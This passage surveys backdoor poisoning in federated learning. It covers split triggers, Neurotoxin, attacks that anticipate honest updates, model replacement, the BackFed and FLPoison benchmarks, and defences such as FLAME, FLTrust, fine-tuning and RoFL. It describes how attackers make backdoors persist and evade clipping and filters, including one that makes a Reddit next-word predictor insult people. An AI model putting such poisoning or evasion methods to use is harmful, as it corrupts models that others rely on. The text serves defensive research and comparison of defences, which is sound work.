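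The finding about extra attackers is the firmest because it held in every repeat. The finding about layout is more tentative, partly because Lian and colleagues added 365 of the 875 runs, including those with separated pieces, after they knew the main results. There were also only five repeats, and if splitting made no difference, all five would still show a difference in the same direction one time in sixteen. All the triggers were small patches on images, so the results may not carry over to trigger phrases or natural objects.

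Splitting the trigger often weakened the attack in other benchmarks too. In the BackFed experiments of Dao and colleagues, where the server chose clients at random, the split trigger reached 37.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the whole trigger 58.2 per cent. On handwriting, the figures were 0.2 and 65.2 per cent. Dao and colleagues attribute the weakness to attackers no longer taking part in the same rounds, and found that the attack improved when they did.

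That explanation does not fit every result. Lian and colleagues also tested attackers who all took part in every round. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the two triggers were within a point of each other at the end of the attack under either schedule. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *SoK*, built a benchmark, FLPoison, in which every client trains in every round. Averaged over many defences, the split trigger reached 39.6 per cent on MNIST and 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 73.3 and 74.2 per cent for the whole trigger. Too little local training may explain part of the gap on MNIST, as it did on Lian and colleagues' small networks.

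### Pieces that work alone

Dao and colleagues describe the distributed backdoor as activating only when all the necessary pieces are present. Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the four bars and found that splitting a trigger instead plants several partly working triggers. In models trained on pieces, the best single bar worked a median of 86 per cent as often as the full trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. One bar alone reached a backdoor accuracy of 80 per cent in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and none of the 60 strictly needed all four bars.

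A defence might remove the full trigger and leave one of the pieces working, but none of the fifteen papers that used the 2020 attack for comparison tested single pieces. Lian and colleagues tested them against Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger from a finished model and retrains the model to ignore it. It lowered the full trigger's accuracy to between 12 and 58 per cent, weakened the pieces too, and reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. No piece kept working after the full trigger had failed. The split trigger with bars in the corners resisted best, with 58.4 per cent accuracy after the repair, compared with 35.4 per cent for the whole trigger in the same layout.

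### Making a backdoor outlast the attacker

Backdoors like those of 2018, which faded after the attacker left, may be gone before the operator releases the model. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) tried to make backdoors last by choosing which parameters carry them.

Their explanation of fading starts with a single parameter that the attacker has changed, which an honest client may push back in any later round. If each honest round has a 5 per cent chance of undoing the change, the change has about an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 rounds. If each round has a 1 per cent chance, that rises to about 60 per cent. An attacker therefore wants to use parameters that honest clients rarely change.

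Parameters that honest clients barely change are common, because a small number of parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. The Neurotoxin attacker uses the global model's changes in the previous round to estimate the next honest changes, then trains the backdoor into all but the few per cent of parameters that changed most. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with edge-case attacks, which exploit rare data rather than rarely used parameters. The 2018 word predictor showed a hint of the same effect, since honest clients seldom changed the embeddings of rare words.

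Zhang and colleagues measured durability by a backdoor's lifespan:

$$l = \max\{\,t : \alpha(w_t, D_{\text{mal}}) > \kappa\,\}$$

Here $t$ counts rounds after the attacker has left, $\alpha$ is the global model's accuracy on the backdoor examples $D_{\text{mal}}$, and $\kappa$ is a threshold, set at 50 per cent. The formula gives the last round in which this accuracy is above the threshold. The paper's text instead describes the first round in which it falls below, which gives a shorter lifespan if the accuracy dips and recovers, as it did in the 2018 image experiment.

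The best-known result comes from a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts and backdoored to complete phrases such as "People in Athens are" with insults. An ordinary backdoor's accuracy fell below 50 per cent after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. With Neurotoxin it stayed above 50 per cent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fivefold gain, and summarise the gain across all ten of their tasks as a doubling. The server clipped updates in every experiment, using the tightest limit that did not disturb training, so clipping did not prevent these backdoors.

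On Reddit the attacker sent as few as 40 of up to 22,000 updates, or 0.2 per cent, a smaller share than in most earlier tests. But it held one of the ten places in each round it attacked, and according to Dao and colleagues these rounds were consecutive. If the server selects clients at random, an attacker needs 10 per cent of the population, or 800 of the 8,000 Reddit users, to fill one place per round on average. An attacker with only a small group of phones therefore could not arrange such a short, intense attack.

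Dao and colleagues found two further problems with Neurotoxin's evaluation. It used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so a high score may only mean that the model had memorised those examples. This matters most for images, where a useful backdoor has to work on new pictures, and less when the trigger is a fixed phrase. The image tests also changed the label of only one class, while most other studies try to make the model give pictures of every class the attacker's label.

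In their own tests, the benefit of Neurotoxin depended on whether the malicious clients shared the same training data. Malicious clients with different data avoid different parameters, so together they alter many that honest clients also use. The benefit of Chameleon, another method for making backdoors last, also depended on shared data.

Lian and colleagues also tried Neurotoxin with a single attacker, for whom this problem cannot arise, and it still gave no benefit. After 100 honest rounds, backdoor accuracy was on average between 0.1 and 4.8 points lower with Neurotoxin than without it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both versions kept about a third of the accuracy they had when the attack ended. Lian and colleagues call this an auxiliary check and warn that their adaptation may be weaker than the carefully tuned original. There is good evidence that Neurotoxin can make a backdoor last longer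 under its original conditions, but little evidence that it does so in general.

### Planning for the honest clients' next moves

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, approached durability by having the attacker simulate the rounds to come. Most earlier attackers looked for an update that works immediately. In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues had estimated what the other clients would send in the next round. Wen and colleagues extended the forecast to several rounds:

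$$\Delta_a^* = \arg\min_{\Delta_a} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\, L(w_{t+i};\, D_{\text{mal}}) + L(w_{t+i};\, D_{\text{trn}}) \Big]$$

The future global models $w_{t+1}$ to $w_{t+k}$ depend on the update $\Delta_a$ that the attacker sends now. The attacker looks for the update that minimises the total error of those models on both backdoor and ordinary examples. It cannot know the other clients' data, so it simulates a few honest clients by training on random batches of its own clean examples. On CIFAR-10, the simulation covered nine steps.

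The server clipped updates, and the attacker could take part only in randomly chosen rounds. On CIFAR-10, the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds and sent 2 per cent of the updates over those 500 rounds. The figures below are backdoor accuracies averaged over the rounds after the attacker last took part and over five runs. The ordinary attack scales its update to the clipping limit without accounting for later rounds.

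| Task | Ordinary attack | Anticipating honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, even data | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Reddit, next word | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 26.9% | 29.9% |

The gain is large on images. On Reddit the accuracy almost triples but remains low, and on tweets the attack hardly helps. Wen and colleagues also tested Neurotoxin in this setting. It lasted longer than the ordinary attack but was slow to take effect, and overall it did worse than anticipation.

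They conclude that clipping is necessary but not sufficient. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stopped their attack, which they had designed specifically against clipping, but none of these rules works with ordinary secure aggregation. Both this attack and Neurotoxin require full control of a client's training, which an attacker would not have under Google's new design. The attacker could still split a trigger.

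### Errors that made attacks look stronger

Dao and colleagues built BackFed, which includes 14 attacks and 17 defences, because earlier papers had used settings too different for their results to be compared. The papers varied in their share of malicious clients, their schedules and even their version of federated averaging. Some weighted each client's update by the amount of data the client reported, which lets a malicious client gain influence by overstating that amount. BackFed weights all clients equally.

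They also found mistakes in the published code. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had preprocessed the picture, although a real attacker can only change the picture itself. The code for 3DFed, an attack meant to evade detection, miscalculated a distance that DeepSight, one of the detectors it was tested against, uses. The error made DeepSight much worse at finding malicious updates.

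A third case, A3FL, is less clear. This attack adjusts its trigger to fool the current global model, and its code allowed poisoned inputs to range from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues say this is impossible because preprocessed inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and report that the attack became significantly weaker when they corrected the range. But a common form of preprocessing subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which produces values outside 0 to 1. Whether the original limits were wrong depends on which form the code used.

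### One malicious round or three hundred

BackFed includes both a single round of model replacement and a longer attack in which malicious clients train on poisoned data, without boosting, whenever the server selects them. The longer attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. The table shows the results for a fixed patch of pixels, with CIFAR-10 first and handwriting second in each cell. Accuracies are averages over 30 rounds, and lifespan is the number of rounds after the longer attack in which backdoor accuracy stayed above 50 per cent.

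| How the server combines updates | Single round, boosted | Repeated poisoning | Lifespan after repeated poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4%, 87.6% | 58.2%, 65.2% | 263, 48 rounds |
| Norm clipping | 0.0%, 0.5% | 48.9%, 66.9% | 127, 51 rounds |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8%, 0.5% | 82.6%, 85.6% | 20, 49 rounds |
| Median | 49.8%, 0.7% | 59.5%, 26.4% | 6, 0 rounds |
| Geometric median | 23.3%, 0.5% | 81.0%, 99.4% | 70, 156 rounds |
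| Krum | 75.8%, 0.6% | 5.1%, 0.2% | 0, 0 rounds |

Model replacement works almost perfectly against plain averaging, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported in 2018, and clipping stops it, as Sun and colleagues reported in 2019. Clipping makes little difference against repeated poisoning because the poisoned updates are not unusually long and, when a tenth of the clients are malicious, about one in ten updates pushes the model in the same direction round after round.

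Krum shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, blocking repeated poisoning but letting model replacement through three times in four. Dao and colleagues explain that boosted updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum treats them as the consensus. They don't specify how many of the ten malicious CIFAR-10 clients took part in the same round. This number matters because neither Krum nor the median can be expected to work once most of the updates in a round are malicious.

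Repeated poisoning was more successful against trimmed mean and the geometric median than against no defence. Both rules reduce the influence of extreme values, but according to Dao and colleagues the poisoned updates differ only subtly from honest ones.

A backdoor that was stronger when the attack ended did not always last longer. With plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the backdoor was only eight points above the threshold at the end of the attack and lasted 263 rounds, while with the geometric median it was 31 points above and lasted 70. Lifespan also depends on the global learning rate, which sets how far the server moves the global model in each round. In BackFed, a low rate made a backdoor slower to plant and slower to fade, and a high rate did the reverse. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 adopts the full average. The 2018 image experiment used the equivalent of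 0.1.

Attackers who boosted their updates did even better on two text tasks, predicting words on Reddit and classifying tweets. They attacked for 200 rounds, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 95 per cent during the attack and for the next 200 rounds.

The hardest attacks to stop used triggers optimised against the current model. One of them, IBA, trains a small network to generate the trigger. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded every time against every rule in the table and was still working when the experiment ended. Part of this success comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, not from poisoning. Optimised triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60 per cent of the time before the attackers had sent any malicious updates.

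Dao and colleagues also tested six detectors that try to discard malicious updates. Against the fixed patch on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum cut backdoor accuracy to 12.2 per cent, but it had the advantage of being given the number of attackers in each round. The other five left backdoor accuracy between 39.0 and 84.2 per cent. BackdoorIndicator, which plants a harmless test task in the model and checks how each client's training affects it, caught two-thirds of the malicious updates, but nearly nine in ten of the updates it discarded came from honest clients. On handwriting data, it flagged 99.1 per cent of updates in rounds with no attacker.

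Dao and colleagues acknowledge that BackFed's re-implementations may contain errors and that it includes no medical data. Every test assumes that a tenth of the clients are malicious, and it is disputed whether that share is realistic for phones. Their CIFAR-10 model was only 74 per cent accurate before the attack, while those of Lian and colleagues reached about 86 per cent.

### Where the two benchmarks agree

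FLPoison covers 15 attacks and 17 defences and, like BackFed, uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its attackers are more persistent than BackFed's because every client trains in every round, and in one setting four of 20 clients are malicious. Across seven data-poisoning attacks, clipping lowered the average success rate only from 57.9 to 54.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7 to 75.6 per cent on MNIST. Krum and Multi-Krum lowered it to about 9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 30 per cent on MNIST. In both benchmarks, clipping does little against attackers who take part repeatedly, and selecting updates by distance does more, at least against ordinary triggers on CIFAR-10.

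Model replacement did worse in FLPoison than in BackFed's single-round test. Averaged over the defences, it succeeded 58.4 per cent of the time on MNIST, and ordinary accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent, compared with 95.1 per cent without an attack, a loss an operator would notice. FLPoison reports that attacks with several settings to adjust, such as the boost factor, often fail when moved to a new task. Simple triggers used by every attacker were the most reliable.

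FLPoison measures success during training and does not report how long backdoors last afterwards. Neurotoxin averaged 25.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, about a third of what the plain trigger achieved. It was therefore weaker while the attack was under way, but this result does not test the claim that its backdoors are longer-lasting.

FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, discards the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise, performed very differently in the two benchmarks. In FLPoison it was among the best defences, with an average attack success of 17.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. In BackFed it caught 11.5 per cent of the malicious updates that carried the fixed patch, and attack success reached 84.2 per cent, higher than with no defence.

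## FLAME and the filtering of suspicious updates

FLAME, the defence that did well in FLPoison and badly in BackFed, combines a filter with clipping and noise. Enough noise to remove a backdoor will also ruin the model. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed discarding or shrinking the worst updates first, so that a little noise could remove the backdoor's remaining effect. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2022.

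### Direction, length and noise

FLAME has a step for each of three kinds of malicious update: those that differ from honest updates in direction, those that differ in length, and those that differ in neither. An attacker who trains heavily on poisoned data produces an update that points in the wrong direction. A boosted update can point in an ordinary direction and still be far too long. A careful attacker can avoid both differences, but this usually weakens the backdoor.

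To compare directions, the server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert_2}$$

The cosine distance between two updates is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Boosting an update does not change this distance, which depends only on direction. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for one dense group that contains more than half of the updates, and the server discards everything outside it. Some earlier filters sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one, which excludes honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Such a filter can also fail against an attacker who plants several backdoors at once, because some malicious updates may land in the same group as the honest ones.

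Next, the server clips the remaining updates. Sun and colleagues chose their length limit by hand, but honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a fixed limit becomes looser. FLAME sets the limit to the median length of all updates received in that round, including the discarded ones. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median above the length of the longest honest update.

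Finally, the server averages the clipped updates with equal weights and adds noise in proportion to the limit:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{k \in A_t} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2 / M_t\right)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \lambda^2 M_t^2 I)$$

$A_t$ is the set of clients that pass the filter, $M_t$ is the median length, and $\lambda$ is 0.001 for images and text. The noise changes each parameter only slightly, but over the 2.7 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 model it adds up to a vector about 1.6 times as long as the longest update the server accepts.

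Suppose five clients send updates to a model with two parameters. A, B and C are honest, and D and E are malicious.

| Client | Update | Length | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | Keeps it |
| B | (1.2, 0.9) | 1.5 | Keeps it |
| C | (0.5, 1.2) | 1.3 | Keeps it |
| D | (−4, 3) | 5 | Discards it |
| E | (8, 6) | 10 | Shortens it to (1.2, 0.9) |

A, B, C and E lie within 31 degrees of one another, and D is more than 75 degrees from all of them, so FLAME discards D. The median of the five lengths is 1.5, so FLAME shrinks E to that length, and E then counts no more than B in the average. The average of the four remaining updates is (0.88, 0.95), close to the honest clients' average of (0.77, 0.97). A plain average of all five would have been (1.26, 2.38). FLAME then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015.

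Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that adding noise removes backdoors. They argue that a model with enough differential privacy has none, because training without the poisoned data would have produced much the same model. This reasoning works when the privacy guarantee is strong, but their image experiments use $\varepsilon = 3{,}705$. That lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of $e^{3705}$, so the guarantee is too weak to rule out a backdoor. Their proof that filtering and clipping reduce the noise required covers only linear models.

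The case for the noise therefore rests on experiments. In one, 40 of 100 clients attacked a model that detects malware in the network traffic of household devices. With noise alone, the server needed a standard deviation of 0.1 to remove the backdoor, and ordinary accuracy fell to 54 per cent. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise removed the backdoor and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

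### What the original tests found

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious. The "disguised" attack in the table is the version of the 2018 attack that trains the malicious update to look normal.

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | With FLAME | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | With FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised, Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| Disguised, device traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |
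| Disguised, CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
| Split trigger, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 3.2% | 57.4% | 76.2% |
| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 42.8% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 79.3% |
| Kept close to the global model, CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 0.5% | 68.8% | 65.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues lost only 0.3 points on Reddit, which is surprising because Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected the median as a clipping limit after it badly hurt their word predictor.

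The filter contributed less to FLAME's defence than its place in the design suggests. On CIFAR-10, only 24 per cent of the updates it discarded were malicious, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from discarding at random. On Reddit it let no malicious updates through, but 78 per cent of those it discarded came from honest clients, the same unfairness that Wang and colleagues found with Krum. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the filter only needs to catch the most harmful updates, since clipping and noise handle the others. In one test on device traffic, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and made their updates resemble honest ones. Filtering alone left backdoor accuracy at 100 per cent, while filtering, clipping and noise together reduced it to zero.

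It is harder to say why FLAME then failed in BackFed. The length of the attack may be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues measured a single round close to convergence when they varied how uneven the clients' data were, whereas BackFed's attackers had 300 rounds in which small remnants of the attack could add up. FLAME's published description can also be implemented in different ways, because its pseudo-code computes angles between whole local models while the text refers to updates. All local models start from the same global model, so they point in nearly the same direction whatever a client has done, and the two versions can group clients differently.

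### A clean dataset as a reference

FLAME compares updates only with one another, so it stops working once malicious clients outnumber honest ones. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a reference of its own. The server collects about 100 clean examples and, in each round, trains the global model on them to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then scores every client by the angle to that update:

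$$T_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert_2}\right)$$

The server rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights. If the server's own update in the earlier example were (0.9, 1.2), D would be at right angles to it and score zero. E would score 0.96, the same as the honest client B. Like FLAME, FLTrust would remove D and shrink E without identifying E as malicious.

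Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. A boosted pixel-pattern attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time against plain averaging and 2 per cent of the time against FLTrust. The model's error rate with FLTrust was 18 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for plain averaging with no attack. Across six datasets, backdoor accuracy with FLTrust never exceeded 3 per cent.

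They also designed attacks specifically against FLTrust, and it withstood them on a digit-recognition task even when 60 per cent of the clients were malicious. However, those attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, so the result is only weak evidence that FLTrust can stop a backdoor adapted to evade it. When Lian and colleagues re-tested FLTrust with backdoors in 2026, it accepted more than half of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10.

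Someone also has to collect the clean data, which must resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. A small representative sample may be harder to assemble for hospitals, whose patients differ.

### Large deviations and small ones

Clean data can also serve to repair the model after the updates have gone in. The server continues to train the merged model on clean examples, which is called fine-tuning, in the hope that the backdoor fades while the main task survives. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, a paper revised in 2026, argue that this repair and the filtering of updates fail in opposite circumstances. They describe an attack by how far its updates lie, on average, from honest ones:

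$$\delta = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{malicious}}] \,\big\rVert_2$$

When $\delta$ is large, the malicious updates stand out, so a filter can discard them or clipping can limit their effect. When $\delta$ is small, they get through but change the model only slightly, and fine-tuning can undo the change. Undoing a large change would take so much retraining that the model would also lose what it had learned from the clients.

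Suppose a filter catches every attack with a deviation $\delta$ above 3, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below 2. An attack with $\delta = 2.5$ survives both, even when they are used together. If better fine-tuning could remove every backdoor with $\delta$ below 4, the pair would leave no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that pairs without a gap exist. They argue that FLAME still leaves one despite its three steps, because filtering and clipping both address large deviations and the noise helps only when attackers are few.

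Fang and Chen (2023) had already found evidence that repairing the merged model, for example by pruning, is not enough on its own. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, three attacks got past three defences of this kind on CIFAR-10 when four of 20 clients were malicious.

Fenaux and colleagues adapted an existing fine-tuning method that begins with large training steps. Those steps often destroyed federated models, so the researchers capped the size of the gradients. They fine-tuned for 100 passes over 2,000 clean images and kept the version with the best ordinary accuracy, since a server that does not know the trigger cannot measure the backdoor.

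### Twenty clients and an attacker who sees everything

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences and tested them against seven, using CIFAR-10 and 20 clients. Their attacker knows the defence and its settings, and sees every honest update before sending its own. Each attack deviates from the honest updates as far as the defence allows. The researchers counted a defence as broken when backdoor accuracy passed 50 per cent.

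In the table, Multi-Metrics is a filter that scores updates by three kinds of distance and keeps the best 30 per cent. Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the averages. The last three columns show the same defence followed by fine-tuning. "Held" means that eight malicious clients, the most tested, did not break the defence.

| Defence | Malicious clients needed, alone | Backdoor accuracy | Malicious clients needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
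|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | Held | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | Held | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | Held | 35.5% | 79.6% |

With eight malicious clients, the backdoor worked at least 98 per cent of the time against every defence used alone. FLAME failed narrowly with two malicious clients, and on MNIST digits it took eight to break it. The three combinations of defences that withstood the attack on CIFAR-10 also did so on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 when the clients had uneven data.

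Some of the combinations that held gave only partial protection. With Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning, the trigger still worked more than a third of the time. Attacks that were not adapted to the defence, such as a split trigger or Neurotoxin, succeeded only 3 to 4 per cent of the time against the same combinations, which is probably close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. The combinations also reduced accuracy. An undefended model under attack by eight clients scored 84.6 per cent, five to ten points more than the three combinations that held.

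Fenaux and colleagues deliberately give the attacker unrealistic knowledge, following cryptographers, who want a system to survive the strongest opponent they can describe so that it will also survive weaker ones. This reasoning supports the combinations that withstood the attack, but a defence that fails against an attacker who sees every honest update might still stop a real one. The clipping result depends less on this knowledge than the others, because an attacker only has to know the clipping limit to send updates as large as it allows, and Sun and colleagues had already assumed in 2019 that the attacker knew it.

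The share of malicious clients matters more for clipping. In the 2018 clipping test it was 5 per cent, or one client in 20. One dishonest member of a 20-hospital consortium would reach that share, but an attacker on a phone network would need to control a very large number of devices.

The server holds 2,000 clean images, equal to 4 per cent of the training set. This is 20 times FLTrust's default and slightly fewer than the average client held. Raising the share above 4 per cent brought almost no further benefit. An organisation that coordinates 20 hospitals might get that much data from one trusted member. Where the data are private messages, the server's operator would have to rely on volunteers or employees, whose typing may not resemble everyone else's.

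The results for filters combined with fine-tuning rely on attacks designed for the filters. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a filter must also be the best attack on the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that gets through. But two updates at the same distance from the honest average can differ in how firmly they embed a backdoor. An attacker who trained a backdoor specifically to survive fine-tuning might do better, so the claim that the gap has closed is still a conjecture, though some encouraging tests support it.

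### Following clients from round to round

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, a defence that aims to make filters harder to evade and needs no clean data. It computes 28 numbers for each update, including its length, its direction and how the change is spread over the model's layers. It examines some of these in pairs, on the theory that an attacker who makes one number look normal will make the other look abnormal. It also compares updates with those it has already accepted, and tracks whether a client's updates keep drifting in the same way.

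Over nine comparisons covering six attacks, FedMAST averaged 1.5 per cent backdoor accuracy and 94.8 per cent ordinary accuracy. One of the attacks was designed to evade FedMAST. In a 200-round run, it succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against FedMAST, 32.8 per cent against FLAME, 99.7 per cent against Multi-Krum and 100 per cent against plain averaging. FedMAST kept ordinary accuracy at 92.3 per cent.

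This attacker was weaker than the one in *Hammer and Anvil*. It knew how FedMAST works but could not see the current honest updates, the server's thresholds or its records, so it had to estimate honest behaviour from models it trained itself. The drift test has no effect until a client has appeared several times, and another of FedMAST's signals starts only after five appearances. Hospitals in a consortium would pass that point within days. Phones take part only a few times each, so the server would have almost no history for them. It would also have to recognise returning phones, which reduces privacy.

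### The price of looking at updates

Krum, Multi-Metrics, FLAME, FLTrust and FedMAST all require the server to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. An operator who wants one of these defences has to give up that protection or provide it another way.

Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME with two servers run by organisations that must not collude. Each client splits its update into two parts, neither of which reveals anything alone, and sends one to each server. The servers then jointly compare, clip and average the updates, but neither has access to any client's full update. The researchers used a simpler clustering algorithm to save time, with little loss of accuracy. Even so, one round with 100 clients and the Reddit model took about six hours, up to a thousand times as long as the ordinary version.

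Nguyen and colleagues consider six-hour rounds acceptable because phones are often unavailable and rounds take time anyway, but such rounds seem too slow for training like that of Google's Japanese keyboard model. Its rounds took about 18 minutes each, and at six hours a round the same training would last two years. Its rounds were also much larger, with 6,500 clients. FLAME compares every pair of updates, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients and about 21 million for 6,500.

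Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it works on the merged model. Clipping requires checking only the length of each update, which a client can prove cryptographically without revealing the update. The two defences could therefore run together under secure aggregation. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, it took four malicious clients in 20 to break the combination, compared with one for either defence alone.

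## RoFL and limits on updates the server cannot see

Sun and colleagues left open how a server could limit updates that secure aggregation hides from it. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023) describes a system in which clients prove that their hidden updates are within the limit. It also reports tests of which backdoors a limit stops.

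### Why the server cannot clip a masked update

Suppose clients A, B and C want to change one parameter by 2, 3 and 40. C is malicious, and the server wants to limit each change to 7. A and B share the mask 61, A and C share 27, and B and C share 85. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 145 becomes 45 and −72 becomes 28.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +61, +27 | 90 |
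| B | 3 | −61, +85 | 27 |
| C | 40 | −27, −85 | 28 |

The server adds 90, 27 and 28 and gets 145, which wraps to 45, the correct total, because the masks cancel.

The server cannot tell from the numbers it receives that C broke the limit, since C's 28 is smaller than A's 90. If the server cut each number to 7, the masks would no longer cancel and the total would be meaningless. It could cut the total from 45 to 21, the largest total that three clients within the limit could produce, but this would shrink the honest updates as well, and C would still account for eight-ninths of the change.

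### Proving a limit on a hidden number

RoFL replaces the masked numbers with commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it fixes a number without revealing it, and the client cannot swap the number later. RoFL uses two public elements, $g$ and $h$, of a mathematical group in which it is easy to compute a power such as $g^x$ but infeasible to work back to a large random $x$. For each parameter, client $k$ sends

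$$g^{w_k}h^{r_k} \quad\text{and}\quad g^{r_k}$$

where $w_k$ is its update and $r_k$ is the sum of its masks. Multiplying powers adds their exponents. The masks of A, B and C add up to 88, 24 and −112, so the server can multiply the three commitments to get

$$(g^{2}h^{88})(g^{3}h^{24})(g^{40}h^{-112}) = g^{45}$$

The server can then find the total, 45, by searching, because it is a fairly small number. It uses the values $g^{r_k}$ to check that the masks add up correctly. Ordinary secure aggregation has no such check, so a malicious client could use the wrong masks and corrupt the total. If the check fails in RoFL, the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients.

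Each client also sends a range proof, which shows that the number in a commitment lies between 0 and some maximum. Every number from 0 to 7 can be written with three binary digits. For example, 3 is 011. A proves that three digits make up its committed number and that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. C cannot produce such a proof for 40, which needs six digits (101000). The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing else about the number. RoFL uses Bulletproofs, which merges the range proofs for all the parameters into one. For 262,144 parameters of eight bits each, the merged proof takes about 1.5 kilobytes.

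The server cannot read the updates, so it cannot clip them itself. Honest clients clip their own updates before committing to them, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof.

### Limiting each parameter or the whole update

RoFL can limit the largest change to any single parameter (the L∞ norm) or the length of the whole update (the L2 norm). For updates with two parameters, a limit of 3 on each parameter accepts (3, 3) and rejects (4, 0). A limit of 4 on the length accepts (4, 0) and rejects (3, 3), whose length is about 4.2.

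Under a per-parameter limit, an attacker can change every parameter by the maximum at once. In RoFL's digit classifier, which has 44,426 parameters, a per-parameter limit of 0.01 stopped a backdoor but still allowed an update of length 2.1. Limiting the update's length to 1.0 also stopped the backdoor, but allowed an attacker to change a single parameter by 1.0, which is 100 times the per-parameter limit.

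A length limit is harder to prove. The client must also commit to the square of each parameter's change and show that the squares add up to less than the limit squared. RoFL still requires a range proof for every parameter, because the arithmetic wraps around and a large update could otherwise appear to have zero length. In the example with 100, a change of 10 has a square of 100, which wraps to 0.

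### Which backdoors a limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested common and rare targets in the same setting to explain why clipping had stopped backdoors in the 2019 Google tests but failed against the rare inputs of 2020. On handwritten digits, the common target was 7s by 30 chosen writers and the rare one was Swedish 7s. On CIFAR-10, they counted green cars as common, although the dataset has only 30 pictures of them, and Southwest planes as rare. The server chose 30 of 3,383 clients in each round for digits and 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10.

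Without a limit on update length, one client that boosted its update could plant a backdoor in a single round. Limits of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped this attack on common targets, even when the attacker adapted to the limit with Neurotoxin or by simulating future rounds. With no limit, an attacker who took part in every round could keep backdoor accuracy above 95 per cent on digits and 80 per cent on CIFAR-10. Limits of 1 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 stopped this attacker with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

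Like FLAME, RoFL can base its limit on the median length of each round's updates. The server cannot measure these lengths, so each client reports the length of its own update, and the limit is set at 1.5 times the median. Clients do not have to prove their reports, because a minority of false reports cannot move the median far. On digits, this limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 during training.

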